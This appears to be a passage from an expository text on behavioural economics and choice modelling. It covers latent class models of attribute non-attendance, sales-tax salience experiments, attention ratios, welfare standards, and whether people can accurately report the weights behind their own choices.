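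Defendants like Reed and Shaw are useful for distinguishing Franklin's rule from the matching heuristic. Reed has only one cue against him, a high-ranking one, while Shaw has several low-ranking cues against him but none of the top three. A defendant with every cue against him doesn't help distinguish the models, because both predict a punitive decision.

*Investigating intuitive and deliberate processes statistically* (Glöckner, 2009) describes Bröder and Schiffer's method for identifying strategies, which compares how probable a person's choices would be under each strategy, assuming a constant error rate. If that rate is 10% for both models, a punitive decision on someone like Reed is nine times as probable under the heuristic as under Franklin's rule, and three such decisions are 729 times as probable. If the models agreed on every case, the ratio would still be 1 after a thousand decisions.

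Such cases can rule out Franklin's rule with particular weights, but they can never rule out the heuristic's twin, which agrees with it about every possible defendant. The same magistrates would also have to decide many of these cases, because benches in London changed from one sitting to the next and each of Dhami's models therefore pools decisions by many people. If half the benches in a court copied the police and the other half copied the prosecution, a model of the whole court could include both cues even though no bench used more than one.

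## Commuters who seem to ignore the fare: not noticing or hardly caring

Dhami had to pool decisions by many magistrates, but transport researchers can get a series of choices from each person by running a *stated choice survey*, which repeatedly asks people to choose between hypothetical options. Each screen might offer three train journeys with different fares, travel times and levels of crowding. Because the researchers set these figures, they can vary the fare independently of the travel time. The answers show how much people would pay for a faster or less crowded journey, which helps governments judge whether a new road or railway is worth building.

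Some people choose between options without using one of the attributes, which is called *attribute non-attendance*. Much of the research on it began when Hensher, Rose and Greene asked car commuters in Sydney which attributes they had ignored (*The implications on willingness to pay of respondents ignoring specific attributes*, 2005). An early version of the work, *Information Processing Strategies in Stated Choice Studies* (Hensher, 2004), reports that 39% of commuters who saw only three attributes said they had ignored the cost. Assuming that everyone had used every attribute raised the estimated value of an hour's travel time by 6% to 44%, depending on the kind of driving. Hensher could not tell whether people ignored attributes that didn't matter to them or were just making the survey easier.

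### Sorting people into groups

People may not accurately report what they ignored, so researchers began to infer it from the choices people made. In 2007, Stephane Hess and John Rose proposed what became the standard method, a *latent class model*, which divides people into groups when researchers can't observe who belongs to which. If the only attributes are fare and travel time, there are four groups: those who use both, only the fare, only the time, or neither. The fare has the same weight in both groups that use it and a weight of zero in the other two. With K attributes there are 2^K groups, so six attributes give 64.

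The usual choice formula gives the probability of a person's whole series of choices if they belong to a particular group. The model averages these probabilities over the groups:

> P(series of choices) = π₁P₁ + π₂P₂ + …

Here π₁ is the share of people in the first group and P₁ is the probability of the series for someone in that group. The researcher finds the weights and shares that make everyone's choices most probable. The supposed rate of ignoring the fare is the total share of all groups with a fare weight of zero.

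In *Inferring attribute non-attendance from stated choice data*, Hensher, Rose and Greene (2012) applied the method to 223 Sydney drivers who had each made 16 choices between routes. The routes differed in time on clear roads, time in congestion, running cost and toll. They found no sign that anyone ignored the toll, which left eight groups. Only 20% of drivers seemed to use all four attributes, and another 20% seemed to use the toll alone.

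Other results are harder to believe. Riccardo Scarpa and colleagues estimated in 2009 that 90% of people in a survey about Irish landscapes ignored the cost, which they would have had to pay every year in tax. Hindsley, Morgan and Whitehead (2026), in *Non-Attendance to Attribute Non-Attendance in Stated Preference Research*, cite a review of 32 studies in which the share of people ignoring the cost averaged 30% and ranged from 0 to 78%.

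### People who hardly care

Hess, Stathopoulos and colleagues argued in *It's not that I don't care, I just don't care very much* (2013) that many commuters who seem to ignore the fare do consider it but give it little weight. The standard model has no group for them because it allows only two fare weights, zero and a single value shared by everyone else.

Suppose a commuter makes ten choices between two tickets that differ only in price, by £1, and picks the cheaper one seven times. The table shows how probable that series is under three fare weights. The first two weights are close to estimates from Hess and colleagues' first survey.

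| Fare weight per £1 | Chance of picking the dearer ticket | Probability of the series |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −8.6 | 0.02% | 6 in a trillion |
| −0.85 | 30% | 0.0022 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.0010 |

If the model allows only −8.6 and 0, the series is more than 100 million times as probable under 0 as under −8.6, so the model classifies this commuter as ignoring the fare. However, −0.85 fits the series better than either of those values.

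The first survey covered 368 rail and bus commuters in the UK. Each made ten choices between three journeys, one of which was their usual trip. The journeys differed in fare, travel time, how often the commuter would have to stand, how often delays occurred, how long they lasted, and whether a free text-message service gave information about delays. According to the standard model, 44% of commuters ignored the fare, 53% ignored the travel time, and between 74% and 81% ignored each of the other four attributes.

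Hess and colleagues then replaced each fixed zero with a second weight estimated from the data. If 44% of commuters had really ignored the fare, the second fare weight should have been close to zero. It was −0.85 per pound, small beside the other group's −11.7 but clearly different from zero. About half the commuters fell into each group. Only the text-message service had a second weight that was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

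People's weights probably aren't limited to two values, either. A *mixed logit* model lets them vary continuously from person to person. Hess and colleagues assumed that the weights follow a lognormal curve, in which most people have modest weights and a few have very large ones. When they combined this with the standard model, so a commuter could either ignore the fare completely or have any weight on the curve, the estimated share ignoring the fare fell to zero.

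They repeated the comparison with 996 UK rail commuters, who each made eight choices, and with 915 people who each made ten in a survey by the airline LAN. The table gives some of the estimated rates of ignoring.

| Survey | Attribute | Standard model | Combined model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rail and bus commuters | Fare | 44% | 0% |
| | Travel time | 53% | 0% |
| | Text messages about delays | 76% | 60% |
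| Rail commuters | Fare | 39% | 16% |
| | Travel time | 42% | 11% |
| | Free wi-fi | 94% | 80% |
| Airline survey | Fare | 25% | 9% |
| | Refund for unused tickets | 81% | 72% |

Continuous variation fits the choices better. In the first survey, a mixed logit with no zero groups has as many parameters as the standard model but makes the average choice about 4.6% more probable. Adding the zero groups raises the probability by only another 0.3%, though the gain is statistically significant.

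The rate of apparently ignoring wi-fi stayed high in the second survey, and the second wi-fi weight was indistinguishable from zero even when the researchers did not fix it at zero. Hess and colleagues find this realistic, because wi-fi on trains may matter to only some travellers. They call the remaining 16% rate for the fare problematic.

So they read a zero weight for wi-fi as indifference but are reluctant to accept a zero weight for the fare. The choices don't justify this difference, which comes from the reasonable assumption that nearly everyone cares about money. All these models estimate effective weights, so even a perfect model could only separate people whose weight is zero from people whose weight is near zero. It could not show whether a commuter with a fare weight of −0.85 is more like Ines, who barely noticed the noise, or Tom, who hardly minded it.

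### Errors in both directions

The standard model can count people who hardly care about the fare as ignoring it, while the version with two free weights can count people who ignore the fare as hardly caring about it. Suppose a tenth of the low-weight group ignores the fare and picks the more expensive ticket half the time, while everyone else in the group picks it 28% of the time. The average is about 30%, the same as a single weight of −0.85 would produce. A researcher would see one small weight and conclude that nobody had ignored the fare. Adding more groups could help, but Hess and colleagues warn that the fitting procedure then often settles on a poor solution or gives two groups the same weight.

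The combined model allows for both commuters who ignore the fare and commuters who hardly care about it, but the split between them depends on the shape of the curve used for the fare weights. On the curve fitted to the first survey, a tenth of commuters have a fare weight less than a seventh of the median, and some of them may be ignoring the fare. With a curve that had fewer people near zero, the model might have put some commuters in the zero group. Conversely, if more people hardly care than a lognormal curve allows, the model can classify the excess as ignoring the fare. Hess and colleagues therefore say only that their model reduces the confusion between the two groups.

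Larger price differences would help distinguish commuters who hardly care about the fare from those who ignore it. When two tickets are 10p apart, someone with a fare weight of −0.85 picks the more expensive one 48% of the time, compared with 50% for someone who ignores the fare. At £5 apart, the first figure falls to 1.4% and the second stays the same. Hess and colleagues acknowledge that a survey may contain too few choices in which a minor attribute could change someone's decision. But a £5 difference is also easier to notice, so it may change the attention that the researcher is trying to measure.

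These models also assume that a person either uses an attribute throughout the survey or never does. A commuter with a fare weight of −11.7 who overlooked the fare on six screens out of ten would pick a ticket that cost £1 more about 30% of the time, as would someone who always noticed the fare but had a weight of −0.85. The simulations in *Stated or inferred attribute non-attendance* suggest that researchers can infer from choices that a person ignored an attribute only if the person ignored it consistently.

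### An infinite willingness to pay

Researchers calculate what someone would pay to save time by dividing the weight on time by the weight on the fare. In the version with two free weights, most commuters in the first survey had a weight of −0.05 for each minute of travel. Such a commuter would pay 26p to save an hour if their fare weight were −11.7, and £3.56 if it were −0.85. The amount grows without limit as the fare weight approaches zero, so the calculation implies that someone who ignores the fare entirely would pay an infinite amount to save time.

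Nobody has unlimited money to spend on a faster train. If a commuter did not look at the fare, their choices contain no information about what they would pay. Hess and colleagues suspect that ignoring the cost is usually caused by the survey and would be rare in real life.

Researchers leave commuters who seem to ignore the fare out of the average, because their implied willingness to pay is infinite and would make the average infinite too. But they keep those who seem to ignore travel time and count them as willing to pay nothing for a faster journey, which lowers the average. In the first survey, the standard model implies that commuters who used both fare and travel time would pay 99p to save an hour. Including the 53% who seemed to ignore time lowers the average to 46p. The combined model gives £6.09 from the same choices, about 13 times the 46p average.

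The higher figure is not very reliable. The standard deviation is £33, because some commuters on the fitted curve have fare weights close to zero and therefore very large values of time. A planner deciding whether to pay for faster trains could reach opposite conclusions from the two averages, and I don't think this survey is enough to tell which one is closer to the truth.

A zero for time causes a similar problem. In Hensher and colleagues' 2012 analysis, 28.9% of drivers seemed to ignore both kinds of travel time. The average value of an hour was 12.77 Australian dollars if those drivers were indifferent to time, and 17.96 dollars if they valued it as much as the other drivers did but failed to use it in the survey. The researchers preferred the higher figure because they assumed everyone values saving time. They suspected the times on offer had differed too little to matter to some drivers.

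Researchers were still fixing some groups' weights at zero in 2026, when Hindsley and colleagues applied a simple version of this method to a survey of 906 people about restoring Sarasota Bay in Florida. Their model had two groups, one that used every attribute and one that used none. The second group made up 24% of respondents, and allowing for it lowered estimates of willingness to pay by 15% to 20%. When they reanalysed a survey of 485 anglers, the second group made up 45%, and most estimates of willingness to pay for being allowed to keep more fish rose by 14% to 27%. Correcting for non-attendance can therefore raise or lower estimates.

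Hindsley and colleagues found 70 suitable choice experiments published between 2021 and 2025 in six environmental and resource economics journals. Three-quarters of them never mentioned non-attendance, and only two made it a main part of the analysis. In one of the two, Whitehead, Howard and Cornicelli (2025) fixed some cost weights at zero and estimated that 25% of people ignored the cost. Vossler and colleagues (2025) let the weights vary freely across five groups. Two of the groups, with 27% of people in one version of the survey, had cost weights statistically indistinguishable from zero. That result doesn't depend on fixing any weight at zero, but a small weight measured imprecisely would look the same.

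### Reasons for ignoring an attribute

Another approach is to ask people why they ignored an attribute. Alemu, Mørkbak and colleagues did this in *Attending to the Reasons for Attribute Non-attendance in Choice Experiments* (2013) and found three kinds of reason. Some people said the attribute did not affect how good an option was for them, which is indifference. Others said they were simplifying the choice, which sounds like inattention, but their choices showed that they had not ignored the attribute completely. A third group gave reasons that amounted to a protest.

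Alemu and colleagues argue that the usual practice of giving all three groups a weight of zero is correct only for people who are indifferent. Dropping those people from the analysis would bias the results. The simplifiers' choices do contain information about their preferences, though a researcher should adjust how much weight they get. The protesters' choices reveal essentially nothing about how much they value the attribute.

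This approach relies on people knowing what they ignored, and often they don't seem to. *Impact of unimportant attributes in stated choice surveys* (Hess, 2014) asked 916 rail travellers whether they had ignored wi-fi, seat reservations or ticket flexibility. Those who said they had ignored wi-fi still chose as if it was worth £1 to them, compared with £5 for everyone else. People who say they ignored something may often mean that they didn't care much about it.

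The mismatch can be worse at the level of individuals. Hess and Hensher (2010), in *Using conditioning on observed choices to retrieve individual-specific attribute processing strategies*, compared what 205 Sydney drivers said with what their choices implied. 16% of drivers said they had ignored time in slow traffic, and the choices of 2% suggested they had, but no driver was in both groups. The researchers admit that their cut-off for ignoring was arbitrary, so this does not prove that the drivers were wrong about what they had ignored.

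How long people spend on a survey page is a clue that does not depend on what they say. Sandorf (2018), in *Did You Miss Something*, recorded these times in an online survey that included two information videos. People who left a page before its video could have finished were more likely to ignore the attributes other than cost, and more likely to use the cost. This makes sense if they missed the explanation of the unfamiliar attributes, since a price needs no explaining. But people who skip a video may also care less about its subject.

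A researcher can also try to change what people attend to. Kassie, Zeleke and colleagues (2022), in *Would a simple attention-reminder in discrete choice experiments affect heuristics*, asked 960 farming households in Ethiopia to choose between livestock markets with different facilities, such as a veterinary clinic or a watering trough. Partway through, the interviewers said that some earlier participants had not paid attention to every facility, and that they expected people to consider them all. Afterwards, a latent class model assigned more people to the group that used every attribute, and the estimated willingness to pay changed significantly for two of the eight facilities.

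The reminder was meant to shift attention, and the result suggests that some of the earlier ignoring was due to inattention. However, the researchers compared the same people before and after the reminder, so practice or tiredness could also have changed their choices. Some farmers may also have started using every facility just because the interviewer said they should.

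## Shoppers and sales tax: measuring inattention by making the tax visible

The researchers in Ethiopia could not know how much a watering trough would matter to a farmer who gave it full attention. With sales tax, a fully attentive shopper should treat a dollar of tax like a dollar of price, because both cost the same. Most US shops leave the tax out of the shelf price and add it at the register, so shoppers pay it whether or not they thought about it in the aisle.

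Chetty, Looney and Kroft (2009), in *Salience and Taxation*, measured inattention to sales tax by making the tax visible to shoppers. For three weeks in early 2006, they put extra tags on about 750 products in a supermarket in Northern California, where the sales tax was 7.375%. Each extra tag hung below the ordinary one and showed the total price with tax. It also repeated the original price in the same typeface, so that shoppers wouldn't think the price had gone up. The chain's managers expected the tags to hurt sales and asked the researchers to avoid the store's best sellers, so the researchers chose cosmetics, hair accessories and deodorants.

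Average weekly sales of the tagged products fell by 1.30 items per category, while sales of other toiletries in the same aisles rose by 0.84. In two similar stores without new tags, the gap between the same two groups of products barely changed. After allowing for that small change, Chetty and colleagues estimated that the tags reduced sales by 2.20 items, or 7.6%.

### Dividing one response by another

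To interpret that figure, the researchers used ordinary week-to-week price changes to estimate that a 1% increase in price reduced sales by 1.59%. A price increase as large as the 7.375% tax would therefore reduce sales by 1.59 × 7.375, or 11.7%.

If shoppers had been ignoring the tax, revealing it should have had the same effect as that price increase. If they had been fully allowing for it, the tags would have told them nothing new and sales would not have changed. The actual fall was 65% of 11.7%, so shoppers seem to have been responding to the tax as if it were 35% of its real size. More generally:

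> attention to the tax = response to a tax increase ÷ response to an equal price increase

This ratio separates attention from value. If w is the value weight of a dollar, and shoppers attend fully to the shelf price, then a dollar of price has an effective weight of w and a dollar of tax has an effective weight of aw, where a is attention to the tax. Dividing aw by w leaves a, however much the shopper cares about money.

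The w's cancel only if a dollar of tax matters as much to shoppers as a dollar of price. Otherwise, a ratio of 0.35 could also come from shoppers who notice all of the tax but mind it only 35% as much as the price. That is hard to believe, since either dollar leaves them with one less to spend. Some shoppers may resent taxes and mind them more than the price, in which case their attention to the tax is below 0.35. The ratio also measures attention to the tax only if shoppers pay full attention to the shelf price. If they took in only 80% of the shelf price, their attention to the tax would be 0.8 × 0.35, or 0.28.

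The same division gives Ines's attention to noise. Her effective weight was −1 before someone pointed the noise out and −5 afterwards, so her attention was −1 ÷ −5 = 0.2. Researchers studying sales tax don't always have to point the tax out, because people's response to the shelf price already shows how they respond to money they notice.

Chetty and colleagues describe two imaginary markets that differ in the way Ines and Tom do. In market A, buyers notice all of the tax, but a 1% price increase reduces sales by only 0.3%. In market B, the same increase reduces sales by 1%, but buyers' attention to the tax is only 0.3. Sales respond identically to the tax in both markets. However, if supply is equally unresponsive to price in each, sellers in A absorb 75 cents of each dollar of tax by lowering their prices, while sellers in B absorb only 27 cents.

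### What else the tags might have done

Most shoppers seem to have known about the tax already, so the tags probably didn't work by informing them of it. The researchers surveyed 91 customers entering the store. Three-quarters gave the tax rate to within half a percentage point, and the median customer knew whether the tax applied for seven of eight products. Sales of untagged toiletries nearby also did not change significantly. If the tags had taught shoppers that toiletries were taxable, those sales should have fallen too.

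People can know about something without using it in a decision. Gabaix's *Behavioral inattention* gives the example of an economist who knows the interest rate but doesn't consider it when buying a sweater. Chetty and colleagues found something similar when they showed 49 students a photograph of the shelves and asked for the total bill at the register for any two items. Only 18% came within 25 cents of the right answer with the ordinary tags, compared with 75% with the new tags.

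A more serious possibility, which the researchers acknowledge, is that the 750 new tags themselves drove customers out of the aisle. If this caused two percentage points of the 7.6% fall, attention to the tax would be 0.52 instead of 0.35.

They therefore also looked at beer, which needed no new tags. Most US states charge two taxes on it. Sellers include the excise tax in the posted price, but add the sales tax at the register. Between 1970 and 2003, states changed their sales taxes 153 times and their beer excise taxes 131 times, mostly independently. On average, an excise tax increase that added 1% to the price reduced beer consumption by 0.84%, whereas an equal sales tax increase reduced it by 0.03%. Sales tax also raises the price of many other goods, which gives people less reason to switch away from beer. Correcting for this raises the sales tax figure to 0.05%, which gives an attention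 of 0.06.

The beer estimate is very imprecise. Taubinsky and Rees-Jones (2016), in *Attention Variation and Welfare*, calculate an approximate standard error of 0.67 for it, compared with 0.18 for the supermarket estimate. The beer data alone are therefore compatible with both full attention and no attention to the tax.

The supermarket estimate also depends on the figure of 1.59 for the response to prices, which may be too high. Shops often cut prices when they advertise a product or expect to sell more of it, so ordinary sales records can mix up the effect of the price cut with the effects of advertising and higher demand. Bray, Sanders and Stamatopoulos (2024), in *Observational price variation in scanner data cannot reproduce experimental price elasticities*, analysed an experiment in which a grocery chain set prices at random for 409 products in 82 stores. A 1% price increase reduced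 sales by an average of 0.34%, while ordinary price changes in 34 other stores suggested a reduction of about 2%.

If the true figure for the Californian toiletries were below about 1.03, the tags would have reduced sales by more than an equal price increase would, and the formula would give negative attention. The tags must then have done something besides reveal the tax. Bray and colleagues' result does not overturn the supermarket estimate, because the products and stores differ, but it makes 0.35 look less certain than its standard error suggests.

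### Different people and different stakes

Taubinsky and Rees-Jones asked people directly what they would pay, so they did not have to estimate the response to prices. Their final sample was 2,998 online shoppers from the 45 US states with a sales tax. The shoppers used a slider to set the highest shelf price at which they would buy each of 20 household products. In the first round, one group faced no tax, another faced their own city's rate, and a third faced triple that rate. In the second round, nobody faced any tax. Some shoppers received $20 and had one of their decisions carried out, so everyone had a reason to answer honestly.

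Someone's two answers for a product reveal their attention to the tax:

> highest price without tax ÷ highest shelf price with tax = 1 + attention × tax rate

Suppose a shopper would pay up to $10.70 for a product with no tax. If the tax is 7% and she allows for all of it, the highest shelf price she will accept is $10. If she ignores the tax, she will accept a shelf price of up to $10.70. If her attention is 0.25, meaning she allows for a quarter of the tax, the limit is $10.52.

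Average attention was 0.25 at the standard rate and just under 0.5 at triple that rate. Ignorance of the tax was again not the main cause, since 52% of shoppers knew their local rate exactly and the average guess was only slightly too low.

These estimates required a large correction. In the group that never faced a tax, the prices people were willing to pay fell by an average of 42 cents between rounds, about as much as the standard tax would have lowered them if people had fully attended to it. Taubinsky and Rees-Jones subtracted this drop, assuming it was the same in every group. They also excluded the 29% of the original 4,328 participants who misunderstood which tax rate applied. Including them lowered the estimates of attention, but they were still higher at the triple rate than at the standard rate.

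Ignoring a small tax can be sensible if working out the total takes effort. Chetty and colleagues calculate that someone who spends $1,000 on a product might lose only $5 by ignoring a 10% tax. The loss grows roughly with the square of the tax rate, so ignoring a 30% tax would cost about $45. In the online experiment, attention almost doubled when the tax tripled, so people responded almost six times as strongly to the higher tax. If the effective weight on the tax had been fixed, their response would only have tripled.

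Rising attention also biases the ratio when a researcher calculates it from tax changes. A tax increase makes people respond to part of the new tax, but it may also make them notice more of the old one. If attention rises steadily from 0.25 at the standard rate to 0.5 at triple that rate, a small increase from the standard rate would produce a ratio of about 0.37 rather than 0.25.

Individual shoppers differed widely from these averages. Taubinsky and Rees-Jones asked shoppers who had faced a tax whether they would have chosen higher shelf prices if there had been no tax. Average attention was close to 0 among the 38% who said no, around 0.5 among the 56% who said "maybe a little", and around 1 among the 6% who said yes. The researchers estimated from these groups that the variance of attention at the standard rate was at least 0.13. For comparison, the variance would have been 0.19 if a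 quarter of people had noticed all of the tax and everyone else none of it.

Taubinsky and Rees-Jones prove that total sales, even if known at every price and tax rate, cannot reveal how much attention varies between people. Measuring one person's attention is difficult even with that person's own answers. Morrison and Taubinsky (2019), in *Rules of Thumb and Attention Elasticities*, had six estimates for each participant but did not treat them as direct measurements of attention, because a person's answers also differ between stores for other reasons.

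### The same ratio for shipping, mileage and fuel

Gabaix defines attention more generally as a person's actual response to a consideration divided by the response they would have if fully attentive. Researchers can estimate the fully attentive response by making the consideration obvious, as the supermarket tags did, or by studying experts. For example, health professionals are less likely than other people to pay extra for a branded painkiller when a cheaper one has the same active ingredient.

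He collected eleven estimates from seven studies, which average 0.44. The table shows most of them, along with the size of each consideration relative to the main price or quantity.

| What people partly overlooked | Relative size | Attention |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Future fuel costs of a car | 58% | 0.76 |
| Shipping costs for CDs on eBay, first estimate | 38% | 0.82 |
| Shipping costs for CDs on eBay, second estimate | 24% | 0.55 |
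| Sales tax at triple the usual rate | 22% | 0.48 |
| A used car's mileage after the first digit | 10% | 0.69 |
| Sales tax in the supermarket | 7% | 0.35 |
| Sales tax in the online experiment | 7% | 0.25 |
| Sales tax on beer | 4% | 0.06 |
| Shipping costs for iPods on eBay | 3% | 0.00 |

Attention tends to be higher for larger amounts. The online experiment, where tax rates were randomly assigned, is better evidence for this than the table, since a used car and a CD differ in many other ways.

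The assumption of equal value is safer for some rows than for others. An eBay bidder spends the same money on a dollar of shipping as on a dollar of the bid, so an attentive bidder should bid a dollar less for each extra dollar of shipping. With fuel, the researcher has to decide how much a dollar spent years from now should matter today. A buyer who notices every future fuel bill but cares less about distant costs than the researcher assumes will appear inattentive.

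Gabaix's framework shows how easily inattention can be confused with preference. He treats people's tendency to put too little weight on the future as inattention, using the same equation that other economists use for a preference for immediate rewards. The equation fits behaviour equally well under either interpretation.

### People who have to choose

Economists can also look for people whose circumstances forced them to consider their options. Someone who moves house may have to choose an electricity supplier, and someone whose insurer cancels their plan has to find another. Such events can serve as attention shifters, as long as they don't change people's tastes.

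Suppose 60% of people who have just moved choose the cheaper of two suppliers, but only 6% of the more expensive supplier's existing customers switch to the cheaper one in a year. If both groups have the same tastes, and existing customers who consider switching choose as the movers do, then 10% of existing customers considered switching that year. But existing customers can avoid paperwork by staying with their supplier, while movers have to sign up with someone. This estimate would therefore count an existing customer who thought about switching and decided it was too much trouble as inattentive. The movers may also have different tastes, especially if they moved to save money.

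*Identifying Inattention and Active Choice in Incomplete Social Assistance Takeup* (Wang and Ahn, 2025) addresses the paperwork problem by studying WIC, a US programme that provides free food to low-income pregnant women, new mothers and young children. Many eligible families don't take part, either because they don't think about it or because they decide it isn't worth the trouble. The study uses monthly records for 2,991 eligible households between 2000 and 2009.

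They assumed that a household taking part one month is fully attentive the next, because it has been using its benefits. This assumption took the place of an outside event that shifts attention. In a typical month, 96.1% of participating households stayed in the programme, compared with 94.4% when they had to prove again that they were eligible. The difference helps show how much the paperwork deters people. Only 4.0% of households outside the programme joined in a given month.

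Joining involves similar paperwork. So if the households outside were otherwise like those inside, 94.4% of them would join upon considering it, and only about 4% could have been considering it each month. But households that never joined may value the programme less. If only 40% would join after considering it, then 10% must have been considering it each month. Wang and Ahn's model therefore allows for differences in benefits and family circumstances, and for lasting, unrecorded differences between households.

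They found that having an infant affects participation mainly through attention. It raises the chance that a household considers WIC by the same amount as an extra $53.68 in benefits would, but it affects the decision itself only as much as an extra $11.38 would.

Attention here means considering the whole decision to take part. Sales tax, by contrast, is one factor in a decision that the shopper is already making. A mother who considers WIC but forgets how much the free food is worth would count as fully attentive in this model, and her mistake would look like a low value for the programme. (Directing someone's attention to a single feature is also possible, and a later section describes robots that do this with the people teaching them.)

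### Attentive choices as the standard for welfare

Once economists have estimated how shoppers choose when they notice the tax, they often treat those choices as the standard for what is good for the shoppers. Chetty and colleagues justify this by assuming that the tax and its visibility affect people only through what they buy, and that people choose what is best for them when they can see the full price.

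Suppose a shopper would pay at most $10.50 for a lipstick with a shelf price of $10, and tax brings the total to $10.74. With an attention of 0.35, she perceives the total as $10.26, so she buys the lipstick and ends up 24 cents worse off than if she hadn't. By this standard, her purchase shows only that she wanted it at a perceived price of $10.26, not at $10.74.

Her mistake can still benefit society, because the government collects 74 cents from a sale that would not otherwise have happened. This is one reason a hidden tax can do less economic damage than a visible one. But the advantage shrinks when some shoppers notice the tax and others don't. A shopper who values the lipstick at $10.60 and notices the tax will leave it, while one who values it at $10.10 and ignores the tax will buy it. Taubinsky and Rees-Jones found that allowing for these differences in attention at least tripled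 their estimate of the economic cost of a small sales tax.

Wang and Ahn apply a similar standard to WIC. They simulated reminding families who had recently left the programme and, separately, messaging current participants about the benefits of staying. The messages kept more families in the programme. But the reminders did more good per dollar of public spending, because they didn't change what a family would choose once it was paying attention, and the families who returned valued the programme more.

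Both of Chetty and colleagues' assumptions can fail. Some shoppers may find thinking about tax tiring or unpleasant, so that making it visible harms them even if it improves what they buy. A prominent tag might also make the tax seem worse than it is, in which case people's choices without the tag could be closer to what they want. The experiments measure how choices with and without the tag differ, but preferring one set is a further judgement, and philosophers have objected to correcting people's choices on this basis (a later section on allocating kidneys considers why).

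The standard also covers only the consideration the researchers made visible. Someone who reads the full price of a lipstick but overlooks an ingredient that irritates her skin would count as fully attentive. Chetty and colleagues acknowledge that their method would not recover what people really want if they overlook other features of a product.

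## People choosing homes and films: checking inferred weights against reports

Economists could measure shoppers' attention to sales tax because a dollar of tax should matter as much as a dollar of price. Few considerations have such a benchmark. Nobody knows in advance how much a quiet street should matter to Ines, so the obvious way to check a weight inferred from her choices is to ask her.

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people often cannot report what influenced them. In one of their studies, 52 passersby looked at four pairs of nylon stockings in a row and said which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the rightmost almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

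Nisbett and Wilson thought that people explain a choice by working out what would plausibly have caused it, rather than by remembering how they made it. The knit of a stocking is a more plausible reason for liking it than its place on a table. If they were right, people's reports will be accurate when the real cause is also the obvious one, and an outsider's guess will be just as good.

Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by asking women to read a file about an applicant for a counselling job. The researchers varied five facts, such as whether the applicant had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, and asked the readers how each fact had affected their opinion of her. The correlation between the readers' reports and the actual effects was 0.94 for judgements of her intelligence but −0.31 for how much they liked her. Observers who never saw the file guessed how such facts would affect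 someone, and they were about as accurate as the readers on every judgement. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that an accurate report is evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess.

That test can miss real self-knowledge, because when the true cause is also the obvious one, an observer will do as well as someone with perfect insight. Adair and Spinner (1981) concluded in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* that comparing people with observers gives confounded results. Each correlation also rests on only five facts. The "actual effects" are average differences between groups of readers, so the study can't show whether any particular reader was right about herself.

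The stockings result can also be read another way. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that researchers have confused a decision process with its causes. A shopper might know that she picked the pair that seemed best made, without knowing that its position made it seem so. A model fitted to her choices would also be misleading, because it would give position a large weight, though presumably nobody cares which end of a table their stockings come from.

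Nisbett and Wilson found one exception. When clinical psychologists and stockbrokers reported how much weight they gave each cue, their answers partly matched the weights researchers had fitted to their judgements. Nisbett and Wilson attributed this to training, since these professionals could recite the rules they had learned.

### A hundred choices each

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people can report their weights in choices they aren't trained to make, between homes or between films. Its five studies had 1,144 participants, of whom 723 made choices and 421 observed someone else's. Each chooser picked between two options 100 times, using a table that described both on nine attributes, such as a home's size and the traffic nearby, or a film's plot and cinematography. The homes were hypothetical,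 but the films were real, and people had to watch the trailer of one they had picked.

The researchers then compared six models of each person's choices. In the standard model, the person weighs all the attributes. In the other five, the person uses a shortcut, such as relying on a single attribute, giving equal weight to every attribute they use, or noting only which option is better on each attribute. The standard model described 40% of the choosers. About half of those choosing homes used a single attribute, compared with 15% of those choosing films.

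After the last choice, people reported how much they had cared about each attribute while choosing, and which shortcuts they had used. The second home study gave each person a different set of choices, to check that the first study's results did not depend on the particular homes it used.

| | Homes, first study | Homes, second study | Films |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average correlation between reported and fitted weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
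| The same, without people who used a single attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| The same, without attributes that people said they barely used | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| People who reported their whole method correctly | 35% | 36% | 47% |

The second row matters because someone who used only one attribute could get a perfect correlation just by naming it. The third row shows that people knew more than which attributes they had ignored. They were less accurate about their method, although guessing would have been right only 17% of the time.

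These correlations surprised specialists. Morris and colleagues described the home studies to 147 decision scientists, who predicted an average correlation of 0.44. The highest prediction was 0.80, made by three of them.

Individual accuracy ranged from near perfect to worse than chance. None of the measured traits reliably predicted it, including scores on questionnaires about self-insight. Researchers therefore don't yet have a good way to tell whose reports to trust.

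The set-up may also have made the task easier than it is in ordinary life. The tables showed people every attribute, as the lists of signs did for the radiologists, whereas Ines has to notice the noise in a real flat herself. The instructions also told people to pay attention to how they were choosing.

Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions*, criticise older studies for asking for more than 100 choices or judgements, which they think tires people and pushes them towards using one attribute at a time. They asked for only 14 choices, each between three homes, and used a statistical method designed for small amounts of data. But Morris and colleagues found in simulations that they needed about 100 choices to measure one person's weights accurately. Researchers may therefore have to accept a rough estimate of people's weights to avoid tiring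 them and changing how they decide.

### Observers who saw only the choices

Morris and colleagues paired each of the 421 observers with someone from the first home study or the film study. For each of the 100 choices, the observer saw both options, waited seven seconds, learned which one the chooser had picked, and clicked on it. The observer then answered the same questions about the chooser's weights and method. Observers, unlike choosers, earned more money for more accurate answers.

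The observers' reports still matched the fitted weights much less closely than the choosers' reports did. Their average correlation with the weights was 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, against 0.80 and 0.57 for the choosers. The choosers' reports explained twice as much of the variance in the fitted weights for homes and five times as much for films, so the choosers pass Nisbett and Wilson's test.

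Choosers may have reported their weights without introspection. A chooser could remember past flats, or simply know that she hates small rooms. Morris and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole gap in accuracy between choosers and observers, because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate about themselves, and observers who resembled their chooser demographically did no better than other observers. But the researchers do not claim to have ruled out this explanation.

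Morris and colleagues calculated the "true" weights from the same choices that observers saw, so those choices contained enough information to recover the weights. A computer that ran their models on the choices would get a perfect score, because its answer is the standard used for scoring. The gap in accuracy between choosers and observers therefore measures how much people miss when they watch 100 choices and try to work out nine weights in their heads. Someone without a fitted model would do better to ask the chooser than to watch, but that is because of the limits of human observers rather than a lack of evidence in the behaviour.

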